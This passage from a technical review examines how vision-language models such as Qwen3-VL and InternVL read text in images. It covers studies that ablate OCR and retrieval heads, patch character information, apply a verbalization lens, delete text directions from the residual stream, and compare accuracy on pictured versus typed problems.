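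Baek and colleagues then switched off the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind, or 20 random ones. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, for questions about document images and about typed passages.

| Model and test | All heads on | OCR heads off | Retrieval heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, document images | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
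| Qwen2-VL, typed passages | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| InternVL2, document images | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2, typed passages | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

In both models, switching off the OCR heads impaired reading from images but hardly affected answers about typed text. In Qwen2-VL, switching off the retrieval heads impaired answers about typed text and also lowered the score on document images by nine points. In InternVL2, switching off the retrieval heads affected neither of these tests, but it lowered the score on HotpotQA, another typed-text test.

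These results are the best evidence that a model could lose some of its ability to read text in images and still copy typed text. But even without the 20 OCR heads, Qwen2-VL kept more than three quarters of its score on document images. And all the test questions were about text, either in images or typed, so the results don't show what happens to a model's ability to recognise objects.

Baek and colleagues also tried to improve reading by adjusting the same heads. Language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token in the sequence, called an attention sink, which carries little useful information. In the four heads with the highest OCR scores, the team took 40% of the sink's attention and divided it among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. If a head gave 0.6 of its attention to the sink, 0.3 to a word and 0.1 to everything else, the word's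 share would rise to 0.48. Scores on document questions rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The same adjustment in retrieval heads changed scores by between −0.3 and +0.3 points. The gains from OCR heads appeared in both models and both document tests, but they are too small to be strong evidence about what the heads do.

In a final experiment, Baek and colleagues replaced the passkey with a single character. In Qwen2-VL, "1" and "i" shared four of their five highest-scoring heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three. They conclude that the heads encode how characters look. But two heads were among the top five for both groups, so similar shapes don't explain all of the sharing.

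### Transcription and the copying of typed text

Answering a question about a document requires finding one piece of text, while transcribing a page requires copying every word in turn. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible for transcribing running text, tables and formulas. For each token that the model transcribed correctly, a head scored a hit if it attended more to the patches over that token's characters than to any other position, including those of typed text.

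They applied this score to Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, both with 2 billion parameters and no extra training for transcription. They separately ranked the same heads by how well each copied typed text in the needle test. The table shows how many heads were in the top 20 of both rankings, and the rank correlation over all heads, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Measure | Running text | Tables | Formulas |
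|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Shared heads in top 20 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen2-VL | Rank correlation | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL | Shared heads in top 20 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL | Rank correlation | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On average, the two top-20 lists shared 73.3% of their heads. Qwen2-VL has 336 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about one. The rank correlations are harder to interpret because they may come partly from heads that do neither task and so rank low for both.

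*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave six VLMs the same needle as typed text and as an image of that text. It scored heads by how much attention went from the question's words to the needle, so a head could score highly without copying the needle token by token. The top 5% of heads for the two versions overlapped by 79% on average, compared with only 51% between finding typed text and finding a picture. In Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, 46 of the 58 top heads for typed text were already among the top heads of Qwen3, the text-only model it was built on. Training on images therefore seems to have adapted many existing copying heads to find text in images as well.

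*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that VLMs use mostly different components for the textual and visual versions of the same task, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. It compares whole circuits, meaning all the components a model needs for a task. The textual and visual circuits shared almost no components at the positions that hold the text or image. Both findings can be true if a model processes pictures and typed text with different components and then uses many of the same heads to move the results to the answer.

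### Damage in both directions

Huangfu and colleagues found that switching off the heads for either transcription or typed copying in Qwen2-VL impaired both tasks, as expected if the two depend on the same heads. They measured transcription errors by edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change to correct the text. Switching off the top 20 heads for typed copying raised the error on running text from 0.11 to 0.62. Recall on the typed needle test fell from 0.91 to 0.36 without the top 20 heads for transcribing running text, to 0.40 without those for tables, and to 0.25 without those for formulas.

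In Qwen3-VL, by contrast, switching off the top 20 transcription heads left typed copying unchanged. In a separate test, switching off its top 20 heads for running text raised the transcription error from 0.01 to 0.41. Huangfu and colleagues switched off 27 heads for each type of image text. Recall on the typed test fell from 1.00 to 0.41 without the table heads and to 0.34 without the formula heads, but only to 0.97 without the running-text heads. Losing the running-text heads therefore badly impaired transcription of running text but had little effect on typed copying, even though the two tasks shared 15 of their top 20 heads. Other heads probably took over typed copying but could not do the same for image text.

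The shared heads might also simply be important for vision in general. To check this, Huangfu and colleagues used POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. This requires vision but no copying. Switching off the shared heads in Qwen2-VL lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, not significantly more than switching off random heads in the same layers. The heads are therefore not needed to detect objects. But POPE answers are only "yes" or "no", so the test doesn't measure whether a model without these heads could still name the object.

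### Swapping one character inside a head

A head that attends to a word might pass on which word it is, or only that there is writing at that place. Huangfu and colleagues separated these possibilities with pairs of images that differed in a single character. In one pair, the first image read "Sample 007 Score = 3" and the second had an 8 in place of the 3. The model transcribed the first image up to the last digit. The researchers then changed the output of the shared heads as follows:

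$$\tilde u = u_A+\sum_{j\in E}\alpha_{Aj}\,(V_{Bj}-V_{Aj})$$

Here $u_A$ is a head's normal output for the image with the 3, $E$ is the set of patches over the digit, and $\alpha_{Aj}$ is the head's attention to patch $j$. The vectors $V_{Aj}$ and $V_{Bj}$ are what the head takes from patch $j$ in the first and second image. The head's attention therefore stays the same, and only the information from the digit's patches changes.

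In this example, the model's raw score for "8" was at first 11.875 below its score for "3", which makes "3" about 140,000 times as likely. The swap reduced the gap to 6.75, or about 850 to 1. It moved the scores towards the new character in every pair, by an average of 4.5 for running text, 2.4 for tables and 2.5 for formulas. The same swap in random heads from the same layers moved them by an average of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The chosen heads must therefore carry information about which character is in the picture, not just whether it contains writing.

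As a further control, Huangfu and colleagues swapped the information at patches far from the digit, which had no effect. This control is weak because the two images differed only at the digit, so there was little difference to transfer, and the heads may have paid little attention to those patches.

The swap never changed the character that the model produced. The 13 to 17 heads in each test therefore carry only part of the information, and the rest of the network still favoured the original character. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did change the answer with a similar swap in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They showed the model a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. When 32 heads took their image information from a second row with different letters, the model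 gave the second row's letter in 93.7% of cases. They had chosen these heads by testing how much each one affected the answer, and they replaced information from the whole image rather than from one character, so the size of the difference between the two studies is hard to interpret.

### Heads that also name objects

The scores above depend on where a head attends. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, scored heads by what they output. They printed random English words on photographs and asked four VLMs with 2 to 34 billion parameters to transcribe them. For each head they took the vector it added at the last position, just before the answer, and used the logit lens to turn that vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average probability of the correct word $w_i$ over $N$ images:

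$$s(l,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(W_O^{(l,h)}\,h_i^{(l,h)}\big)[w_i]$$

The vector $h_i^{(l,h)}$ is the head's output for image $i$, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ converts it to the width of the residual stream. Most of the high-scoring heads were in late layers. In every model, replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages left the model unable to transcribe the words. Doing the same to random heads from late layers impaired transcription less.

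Feucht and colleagues then forced these heads to attend to parts of a photograph without any writing. Qwen3-VL was still instructed to transcribe a word, but it answered "feathers" when the heads attended to a bird's wing and "branch" when they attended to a branch. The researchers therefore call them verbalization heads. The heads also attend to objects without being forced to. In the smallest model, the two highest-scoring heads attended to a subtitle when the model was prompted to transcribe text, and to a cartoon mouse when it was prompted to name the animal in the picture.

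Directing attention heads to an image region can make a model describe that region, even if the heads weren't chosen for their role in reading. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) identified 100 heads in Qwen3-VL that attend to whichever panel of a comic strip the model is describing. Forcing these heads to attend to a different panel made the model describe that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Feucht and colleagues found that 29 of the 100 heads were also among their verbalization heads. About 10 would overlap by chance, so the two groups are related but mostly separate.

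### From heads to a verbalization lens

Redirecting the heads to every patch in turn would require a separate run of the model for each one. Feucht and colleagues instead combined the heads into a single matrix. The matrix that sets what a head copies is the product of two others: $W_V$, which extracts information from a token, and $W_O$, which writes it into the residual stream. The researchers added up these products, called output-value matrices, for the top 10% of heads:

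$$L=\sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\text{top }10\%}W_O^{(l,h)}\,W_V^{(l,h)}$$

Multiplying a patch's vector $a$ by $L$ has roughly the same effect as making all the heads attend to that patch and adding their outputs. Applying the logit lens to $La$ then gives a list of likely words. The researchers call this readout the verbalization lens.

The verbalization lens works from layer 0 of the language model, where the patch tokens arrive from the image encoder and connector. Patches over the printed word "PATHWAY" gave "pathway", and patches over clouds gave "cloud". The ordinary logit lens gave mostly noise in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues also used the highest probability of an object's name on any patch to decide whether the object was in a photograph. The verbalization lens was almost always right on this test, but it was only slightly better than the ordinary lens at locating the object. In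 the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it scored 0.19 and the ordinary lens scored 0.16, where 1 means a perfect match with the object's outline. One possible reason for the low scores is that some patch tokens store information about the whole picture.

These results show that image tokens already contain much of an object's or word's meaning when they enter the language model, and that a single matrix can translate this meaning into vocabulary. But like the ordinary logit lens, the verbalization lens does not distinguish an object from its written name, which would limit its usefulness for monitoring text in images.

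### Turning an ant into an iPod

To test whether the model uses this information, Feucht and colleagues applied the matrix $L$ in reverse. The model has a vector $u_c$ for each word $c$ in its vocabulary, which it uses to calculate that word's score at the output. Multiplying $u_c$ by the inverse of $L$ should give a direction $v_c$ that represents the word's meaning inside a patch token. An exact inverse would hugely magnify the directions that $L$ shrinks almost to zero, so the researchers inverted $L$ using only its strongest directions, which account for 60% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values).

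To replace one concept with another, they changed every image token $a$ at every layer:

$$\lambda=\frac{a\cdot v_{\text{remove}}}{\lVert v_{\text{remove}}\rVert^2},\qquad a^{*}=a-\lambda\,v_{\text{remove}}+\alpha\lambda\,v_{\text{add}}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the old concept is present, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new one. Suppose "ant" is the direction (1, 0), "iPod" is (0, 1) and $\alpha$ is 4. A token over the insect has the value (3, 1), so $\lambda = 3$ and the token becomes (0, 13). A token over a leaf has the value (0, 1), so $\lambda = 0$ and the token stays the same.

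After this edit, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL described a close-up of an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem, with the ant's glossy, reddish-brown surface. The larger model described a photograph of a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a car, since the wheels, licence plate and driver were still there. Feucht and colleagues repeated the edit on 256 random photographs and had another AI model rate the descriptions. Edits made with $v_c$ worked better than edits made directly with the vocabulary vectors $u_c$.

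The edits show that directions derived from reading heads also affect how the model describes objects, but not that the model needs these heads to recognise objects. The edits worked best when $\alpha$ was greater than 1, that is, when the new concept was stronger than the old one had been. This may be because some information about the original object remained.

Feucht and colleagues tested this more directly by switching the heads off and asking ordinary questions about pictures. In the smaller Qwen3-VL, this had no effect on questions with yes-or-no or numerical answers. On other questions, such as what type of food is in a picture, accuracy fell slightly more than when they switched off the same number of random heads. This helps to explain the POPE result, since a model can answer "yes" without naming anything. Switching off all the verbalization heads would therefore stop a model from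 reading single words, but would also make it somewhat worse at naming objects in pictures.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The term "OCR head" covers different sets of heads in these studies.

| Study | Task | What earns a high score | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Find a passkey or sentence in pictures of text | Attending to any part of the answer | About 50 to 60% of the way through the language model, according to Steinberg and Gal |
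| Huangfu and colleagues | Transcribe text, tables and formulas | Attending to the characters that the model is writing | About two thirds of the way through, on average, in Qwen2-VL |
| Feucht and colleagues | Transcribe one word on a photograph | Producing an output that decodes to the word | Mostly late layers |

Part of the disagreement between Baek and colleagues and Huangfu and colleagues comes from how they measured overlap. In Qwen2-VL, 13 heads passed Huangfu and colleagues' threshold for transcribing running text and 31 passed their threshold for copying typed text. Twelve heads passed both, which is 92% of the 13 transcription heads. But the Jaccard similarity of the two sets is 12/32 = 0.375, close to the 0.347 that led Baek and colleagues to call the heads distinct.

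Baek and colleagues found more heads for image text than for typed text, but Huangfu and colleagues found fewer. This could be because Baek and colleagues used a looser rule, which also counts heads that attend to the general area of an answer. The studies also used different sizes of Qwen2-VL, so the difference may also come from the models themselves.

The verbalization heads appear in late layers, probably because their score relies on the logit lens, which works best near the final layer. A head in a middle layer could carry all the letters of a word and still score close to zero.

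Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, show that selecting heads by attention can give a very different set from selecting them by output. They gave four VLMs several photographs with a question about one of them. They ranked the heads by whether they attended to the right photograph, and separately by whether a small trained network could identify that photograph from the head's output. The two lists of 100 heads shared only 35 to 47. Switching off heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently, while switching off heads on only one list had weaker or less reliable effects. The task involved no reading, but the result is a reason to be careful with OCR heads chosen by attention alone.

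The heads may also carry different kinds of information. The character swap shows that the heads found by Huangfu and colleagues transmit spelling. Feucht and colleagues used only real words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so their heads could be transmitting spelling, meaning or both. A test with invented words, which have letters but no meaning, would help distinguish these possibilities. Both teams studied the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so comparing their lists of heads would show whether transcription and naming use the same heads.

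There is evidence that late heads carry the meaning of a drawn shape rather than a specific word for it. Gandikota and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to name a shape in English, German, French or Chinese. They replaced the output of the 32 heads with what the same heads produced for a different picture and a question in another language. In 82% of cases, the model named the new shape in the language of the original question. Another 16 heads set the language. When the team repeated its search for heads using drawn shapes or objects instead of letters, it found a partly different set, so the model does not use all the same heads for reading and naming.

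### The cost of cutting the heads

The studies suggest that switching off reading heads would do little harm to a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects. The effect on copying typed text depends on the model and on which heads researchers choose. Removing a broad set of retrieval heads is too destructive. Li and colleagues combined the top heads from several tests, including tests of finding pictures, and switched them off in Qwen3-VL. Accuracy on reasoning tests with images fell by an average of 24 points when the model answered directly, much more than when they switched off random heads.

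Switching off only the heads that attend most selectively to image text may remove too little of a model's ability to read it. Steinberg and Gal switched off 93 such heads in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Reading accuracy fell by only 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 for random heads, and the model became 5 points better at counting objects. They suppressed reading much more by removing a few directions from the residual stream, which affects every head that takes input from it.

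One reason cutting heads can fail is that the text reaches the answer by more than one route. Gandikota and colleagues stopped their 32 heads from attending to the image at the position where Qwen3-VL was about to name the letter. The model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the name of the shape and the answer had already picked up the letter from the image. Blocking both routes reduced this to 2.6%.

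## Where image text enters the language model

Switching off attention heads leaves other routes from the picture to the answer. Steinberg and Gal instead deleted information from the residual stream at every token position in a layer, so that no later head could read it from there. They wanted to find out at what depth VLMs depend most on image text, and whether a model can lose that text but keep its other abilities. They tested Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, and InternVL3.5 with 4 billion.

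### Finding and deleting the text directions

The method starts with pairs of pictures. Steinberg and Gal took 315 first-person photographs from EgoTextVQA, which contain everyday writing on signs, labels and screens. An inpainting model, which fills a gap in a picture with plausible background, painted over the writing. They ran both versions through the VLM and subtracted the activations at each layer $\ell$:

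$$\Delta h_\ell=h_\ell^{\text{original}}-h_\ell^{\text{painted out}}$$

Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The first component is the single direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation, the second accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. To suppress the text, they subtracted each vector's share of the top $N$ components $p_i$, which all have length 1:

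$$h_\ell'=h_\ell-\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_\ell\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and a token over a sign had the value (4, 5) with the writing and (1, 1) with the writing painted out. The difference is (3, 4), which scales to the unit direction $p$ = (0.6, 0.8). The original vector's component along $p$ is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4, and subtracting 6.4$p$ leaves (0.16, −0.12). The painted-out vector's component is 1.4, and subtracting 1.4$p$ also leaves (0.16, −0.12). The rest of the network now receives the same vector for both pictures, as intended. This vector differs from the original (1, 1) of the painted-out picture because the projection also removes whatever the scene itself contributed along $p$.

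In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which has 2,560 dimensions, the first component at layer 17 accounted for 72.9% of the variation. A single direction can hardly distinguish thousands of words, so it more likely encodes the presence or amount of writing than its spelling, though Steinberg and Gal did not test which. Deleting only the first component in each of layers 16 to 20 lowered reading accuracy by 86.1 percentage points, even though this left most directions that might encode the letters untouched.

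### Bands of sensitive layers

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was most sensitive in layers 16 to 20 of 36, around the middle of the model, and the 8-billion version at layer 17. Phi-4 was most sensitive in layers 3 to 9 of 32, and InternVL3.5 in layers 2 and 3 of 36. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to how visual features enter the language model. They suggest that Qwen3-VL can process text later because it uses DeepStack, which adds more visual features in the first three layers. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 receive all their visual features at the input and, on this account, have to process text immediately.

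They then applied the directions learned from EgoTextVQA to two other test sets: OCRBench, which covers many kinds of reading, and InfoVQA, which contains questions about infographics. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and the layer where it occurred.

| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 69.6 (layer 18, 50% depth) | 30.8 (layer 30, 83%) | 22.0 (layer 4, 11%) |
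| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 62.4 (layer 26, 93%) | 20.0 (layer 26, 93%) | 72.0 (layer 26, 93%) |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 (layer 8, 25%) | 4.0 (layer 1, 3%) | 18.0 (layer 10, 31%) |
| InternVL3.5 | 75.3 (layer 2, 6%) | 69.0 (layer 2, 6%) | 29.0 (layer 17, 49%) |

The directions carry over to other kinds of text, except in Phi-4 on OCRBench. The depth of greatest sensitivity is much less stable. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the most sensitive layer was in the middle of the network on one set, near the end on another, and near the beginning on the third. InternVL3.5 was most sensitive at half depth on infographics. The smallest Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, but its largest drop was near the output on all three sets. It also had a second, broader band of sensitivity around layers 8 to 15.

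Signs and infographics may well depend on different layers, as Steinberg and Gal suggest. But these figures are maxima over many layers, so when several layers have similar effects, chance can determine which one shows the largest effect. The evidence for a band at half depth comes mainly from two models of the same family with the same number of layers.

### What the models lost besides reading

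Steinberg and Gal measured side effects with tests of counting (CountBench), spatial relations (EmbSpatial) and general questions about photographs (RealWorldQA). The table shows percent accuracy before and after an intervention they highlight for each model.

| Model and layers changed | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion, layers 17–19 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
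| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, layers 17–19 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion, layer 12 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4, layer 8 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5, layer 2 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

Only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was largely unharmed. Deleting three components in layers 16 to 20 raised its counting accuracy by as much as 6.9 points, to 98.3%. The researchers suggest that reading competes with other visual processing for space in the residual stream. This has some support, since counting improved when they switched off text-selective heads but worsened by an average of 6.8 points when they switched off the same number of random heads.

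The gain is fragile, however. Counting got worse in 6 of the 14 settings tested on this model. Deleting five components in layers 17 to 19 raised counting accuracy by 4.3 points, but including layer 20 as well led to a loss of 18.5 points. Some of the published figures also conflict. For three components in layers 17 to 20, one table gives a gain of about 2 points and another a loss of 3.5. The scoring also accepts any response that contains the correct answer, so a model that started counting aloud, "one, two, three", could score higher without counting better.

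InternVL3.5 did worse on every task, and deleting five components at layer 2 left it answering only 4% of spatial questions and 6% of general ones correctly. The researchers conclude that receiving all visual features at the input ties reading closely to the rest of vision, but the results from their control layers suggest otherwise. Deleting five components in layers 19 to 22 lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points, almost as much as the 76.8 points from deleting one component in layers 2 and 3. Accuracy on counting and general questions changed by at most a point, and spatial accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 65.5%. InternVL3.5 can therefore lose most of its reading ability and keep most of its other abilities if the deleted components are in late enough layers. Deleting components at layer 2 may have hurt the other tasks because it damaged visual information that every later layer needs.

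### Whether there is a bottleneck

Painting out a word also changes the picture in other ways, such as leaving smudges or removing part of a sign. To check for this, Steinberg and Gal repeated the procedure with a second inpainting model and with simple blurring. Reading dropped by 67.8 and 64.2 points, close to the original 69.6. Directions obtained by painting out text-free areas of similar number, size and shape lowered reading by only 0.1 points, so the effect is specific to areas with text. It may still include things that usually accompany text, such as the surface of a label, because Steinberg and Gal enlarged each text area by 10% before painting over it.

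A more serious gap is that Steinberg and Gal never tested whether the altered models could still read typed words. The projection acts on all tokens, including the typed question and the answer as the model writes it. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL must still have understood its typed questions, since it answered questions about counting and space almost as well as before or better. But copying a word is a different task. A simple control would be to type the words from a sign into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. If it failed, the deleted directions would be involved in handling words in general. This control matters most for the smallest Qwen3-VL, where the researchers suggest that the sensitive layers near the output prepare text for the answer. Deleting directions there could stop the model from writing a word, whether it had read it in the image or in the prompt.

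The word "bottleneck" can also mislead, because the text has to pass through every layer between the input and the answer. A layer where the deletion does little harm must still carry the text, but in directions that the method missed or spread over too many directions for it to remove. The sensitive layers are therefore those where a few directions matter a great deal, which are not necessarily the layers where text first becomes available. The drops in accuracy also reflect more than the amount of information deleted. Removing five components at layer 18 alone lowered the reading accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 72.7 points, but removing five at each of layers 17, 18 and 19 lowered it by only 56.2. Part of the damage probably comes from giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

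### Other ways to measure the depth

In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) tested at which layers the answer draws on the image by blocking attention from the question and answer to the passage that contained the evidence, one layer at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the answer drew on a pictured passage between layers 14 and 30 of 36, and on the same kind of passage in typed form between layers 12 and 28. The range for the pictured passage includes the layer 17 that Steinberg and Gal found for the same model, but it is much wider than a band of four or five layers. The two ranges also suggest that the model retrieves image text and typed text at similar depths, which makes the missing test on typed words more important.

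Shi also applied the logit lens to the image tokens. The words in the image became decodable only from layer 24, after the model had already taken most of the information it used for its answer from the image. The words may still have been present earlier, because the logit lens is biased towards what a model would output next. *LatentLens* (2026) illustrates this bias with a model built on CLIP. At an image token over the word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", a likely next word, while a method that compared image tokens with the vectors of words in real sentences gave "couch". The verbalization lens of Feucht and colleagues revealed linguistic information in Qwen3-VL's image tokens from the first layer, where the logit lens could not detect it. Image tokens can therefore hold such information long before the model uses it to answer, and even longer before the logit lens detects it.

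Results from other models count against the proposed link between architecture and depth. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which receives all its visual tokens at the input. The researchers swapped the visual tokens between paired pictures at different layers and recorded how often the answer changed. The effect on reading peaked sharply at layer 22 of 28, where 92.8% of answers changed, while the effect on counting peaked at layer 12, with 87.4%. This model should have read text in its early layers if the account based on DeepStack were right. Baek and colleagues also found OCR heads about halfway through the network in models without DeepStack.

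The different peaks for counting and reading suggest another explanation for the side effects. If a model has already extracted the number of objects by the time it retrieves text, deleting text directions late in the network will leave counting intact. That would fit the results of the late deletions in InternVL3.5 without assuming that reading and counting compete for space.

### What DeepStack contributes to reading

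The trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gets nearly all the visual information it needs for reading at the input, where Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 also receive theirs. Du and colleagues tested this by replacing visual features with zeros while the model answered questions about scanned documents. It scored 78.6 out of 100 with all features, 76.1 without those DeepStack adds after the input, and 7.1 without those at the input. If DeepStack delayed reading because the model had to combine several sets of features, the later additions should have mattered more.

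A possible reason is that Qwen3-VL's input receives the image encoder's final output, while the features added later come from the encoder's intermediate layers. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared features from different depths of CLIP and found that the deep layers were essential for reading, while shallow and middle layers did better on counting and locating objects.

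DeepStack may still help during training. The Qwen Team trained a smaller test model with and without it. DeepStack raised the score on OCRBench from 81.0 to 83.6 and on document questions from 89.5 to 91.1, but made no difference on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. The later additions matter more in some other models. In IBM's Granite Vision, lowering the resolution of either set of features alone reduced the score on document questions by 22 to 23 points, and lowering both reduced it by 61.

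### Fine detail and the way images enter

Phi-4, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL differ in training data and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of how visual features enter the language model. Suharitdamrong and colleagues avoided this problem by training their input-only and layer-by-layer designs on the same data. To learn why the input-only design read text best, they treated the visual tokens at each layer as an image, with one token per pixel, and measured how much fine and coarse variation it contained.

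In the input-only design, fine detail increased through the early and middle layers, then fell sharply in the last ones. At nearly every layer, it was greater for documents and charts than for ordinary photographs. The layer-by-layer designs had less fine detail overall and no such difference between tasks. Filtering out fine detail in one quarter of the network at a time hurt the input-only design's reading mainly when the filter was applied to either of the two middle quarters. This is further evidence that a model that receives the whole image at the input need not process text early.

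The filter hurt the input-only design most, but some of that difference would appear even if all the designs relied equally on fine detail. In the input-only design, detail removed at one layer is also missing from the visual tokens that every later layer receives. The layer-by-layer designs supply fresh visual features at each layer, so the damage stays within the filtered quarter.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also removed about 200,000 text-heavy examples from the 700,000 used in training. The input-only design then did worse on nearly every test, including tests of general vision, while the layer-by-layer designs improved on several. Training on these examples seems to help the input-only design with other visual tasks.

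A second controlled comparison found a much smaller advantage for the input-only design. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to take in images either as input tokens or through cross-attention, which keeps the visual vectors outside the stream. The table gives their scores.

| Test | Input tokens | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Charts (ChartQA) | 80.0 | 75.9 |
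| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 74.4 | 73.8 |

The two teams used different forms of cross-attention, and Böhle and colleagues trained on larger images, up to 952 pixels on a side compared with 384 in most of the other team's experiments. These implementation differences may partly explain the large gap that Suharitdamrong and colleagues found. In both comparisons, putting visual tokens in the stream worked better for charts and infographics, where small text has to be combined with layout.

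In a smaller experiment, Böhle and colleagues passed the visual vectors through the language model's MLPs, so that they changed from layer to layer but still did not attend to one another. Scores rose by 2.4 points on charts and documents and by 2.5 on text in images, but fell by 0.9 on general questions. Reading thus benefits from further processing of the visual vectors inside the language model, even without the exchange of information between patches that Suharitdamrong and colleagues emphasise.

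The number of visual tokens affected scores on charts and documents more than how the tokens entered the language model. When Böhle and colleagues compressed each image from 1,156 tokens to 128 before inserting them at the input, the average score on charts and documents fell from 74.2 to 62.7, while the average on general questions fell from 60.6 to 57.8. Switching from input tokens to cross-attention lowered the chart and document average by only about 3 points.

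## The same text compared as an image and as typed words

Steinberg and Gal's results don't show whether the model uses the directions they deleted only for text in images or for words in general. Matched comparisons test this more directly. Researchers give a model the same content as typed tokens and as pixels, then compare its answers or internal vectors. Any consistent difference must come from the form of the input, but not necessarily from the look of the letters. An image usually takes up more tokens than the same text, and the questions that come with images in training differ from those that come with text alone.

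### Reading a problem and solving it

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven VLMs the same tasks in five ways. In three of these, the researchers typed everything, put everything in an image, or typed the general instruction and put the question in an image. The other two separate reading from reasoning. In one, the model had to transcribe the image and solve the problem in a single response. In the other, it only transcribed the image, and the researchers then gave it the transcript as a new typed prompt. A model that fails on the image but succeeds on its own transcript must have read the problem well enough to solve it.

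The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words.

| Model | All typed | All in the image | Typed instruction, question in image | Transcribe and solve at once | Solve from own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion parameters | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
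| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |

Qwen3-VL lost 63 points when the problem was in an image and regained all of them when it worked from its own transcript. InternVL3 shows the same pattern. Poor reading cannot explain these losses, or why Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.9% with everything in the image but 4.5% when only the instruction was typed. The arrangement of the prompt probably changed how the model answered. The scores of zero for transcribing and solving at once may likewise reflect unusable answers rather than an inability to do either task.

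The loss also depends on the task. Qwen3-VL lost 7.4 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, but only 0.7 on ARC, which consists of school science questions. The loss was largest on maths problems, which suggests that the difficulty is in working through several steps.

### Shorter answers to pictured problems

Qwen3-VL's responses averaged 618 characters for typed input and 32 for images. One problem was to find how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall. From typed text, the model worked out that the hiker had one hour left for six miles, and it answered 6. From the image, it answered 12 without showing its working. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input suppresses step-by-step reasoning. Models may have learned to do this because questions about images in training often have short answers.

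Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors on typed input and 16.7% on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They infer that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact. But Qwen3-VL got about 11 times as many maths problems wrong in image form, so any type of error whose share stayed constant would have become about 11 times as common.

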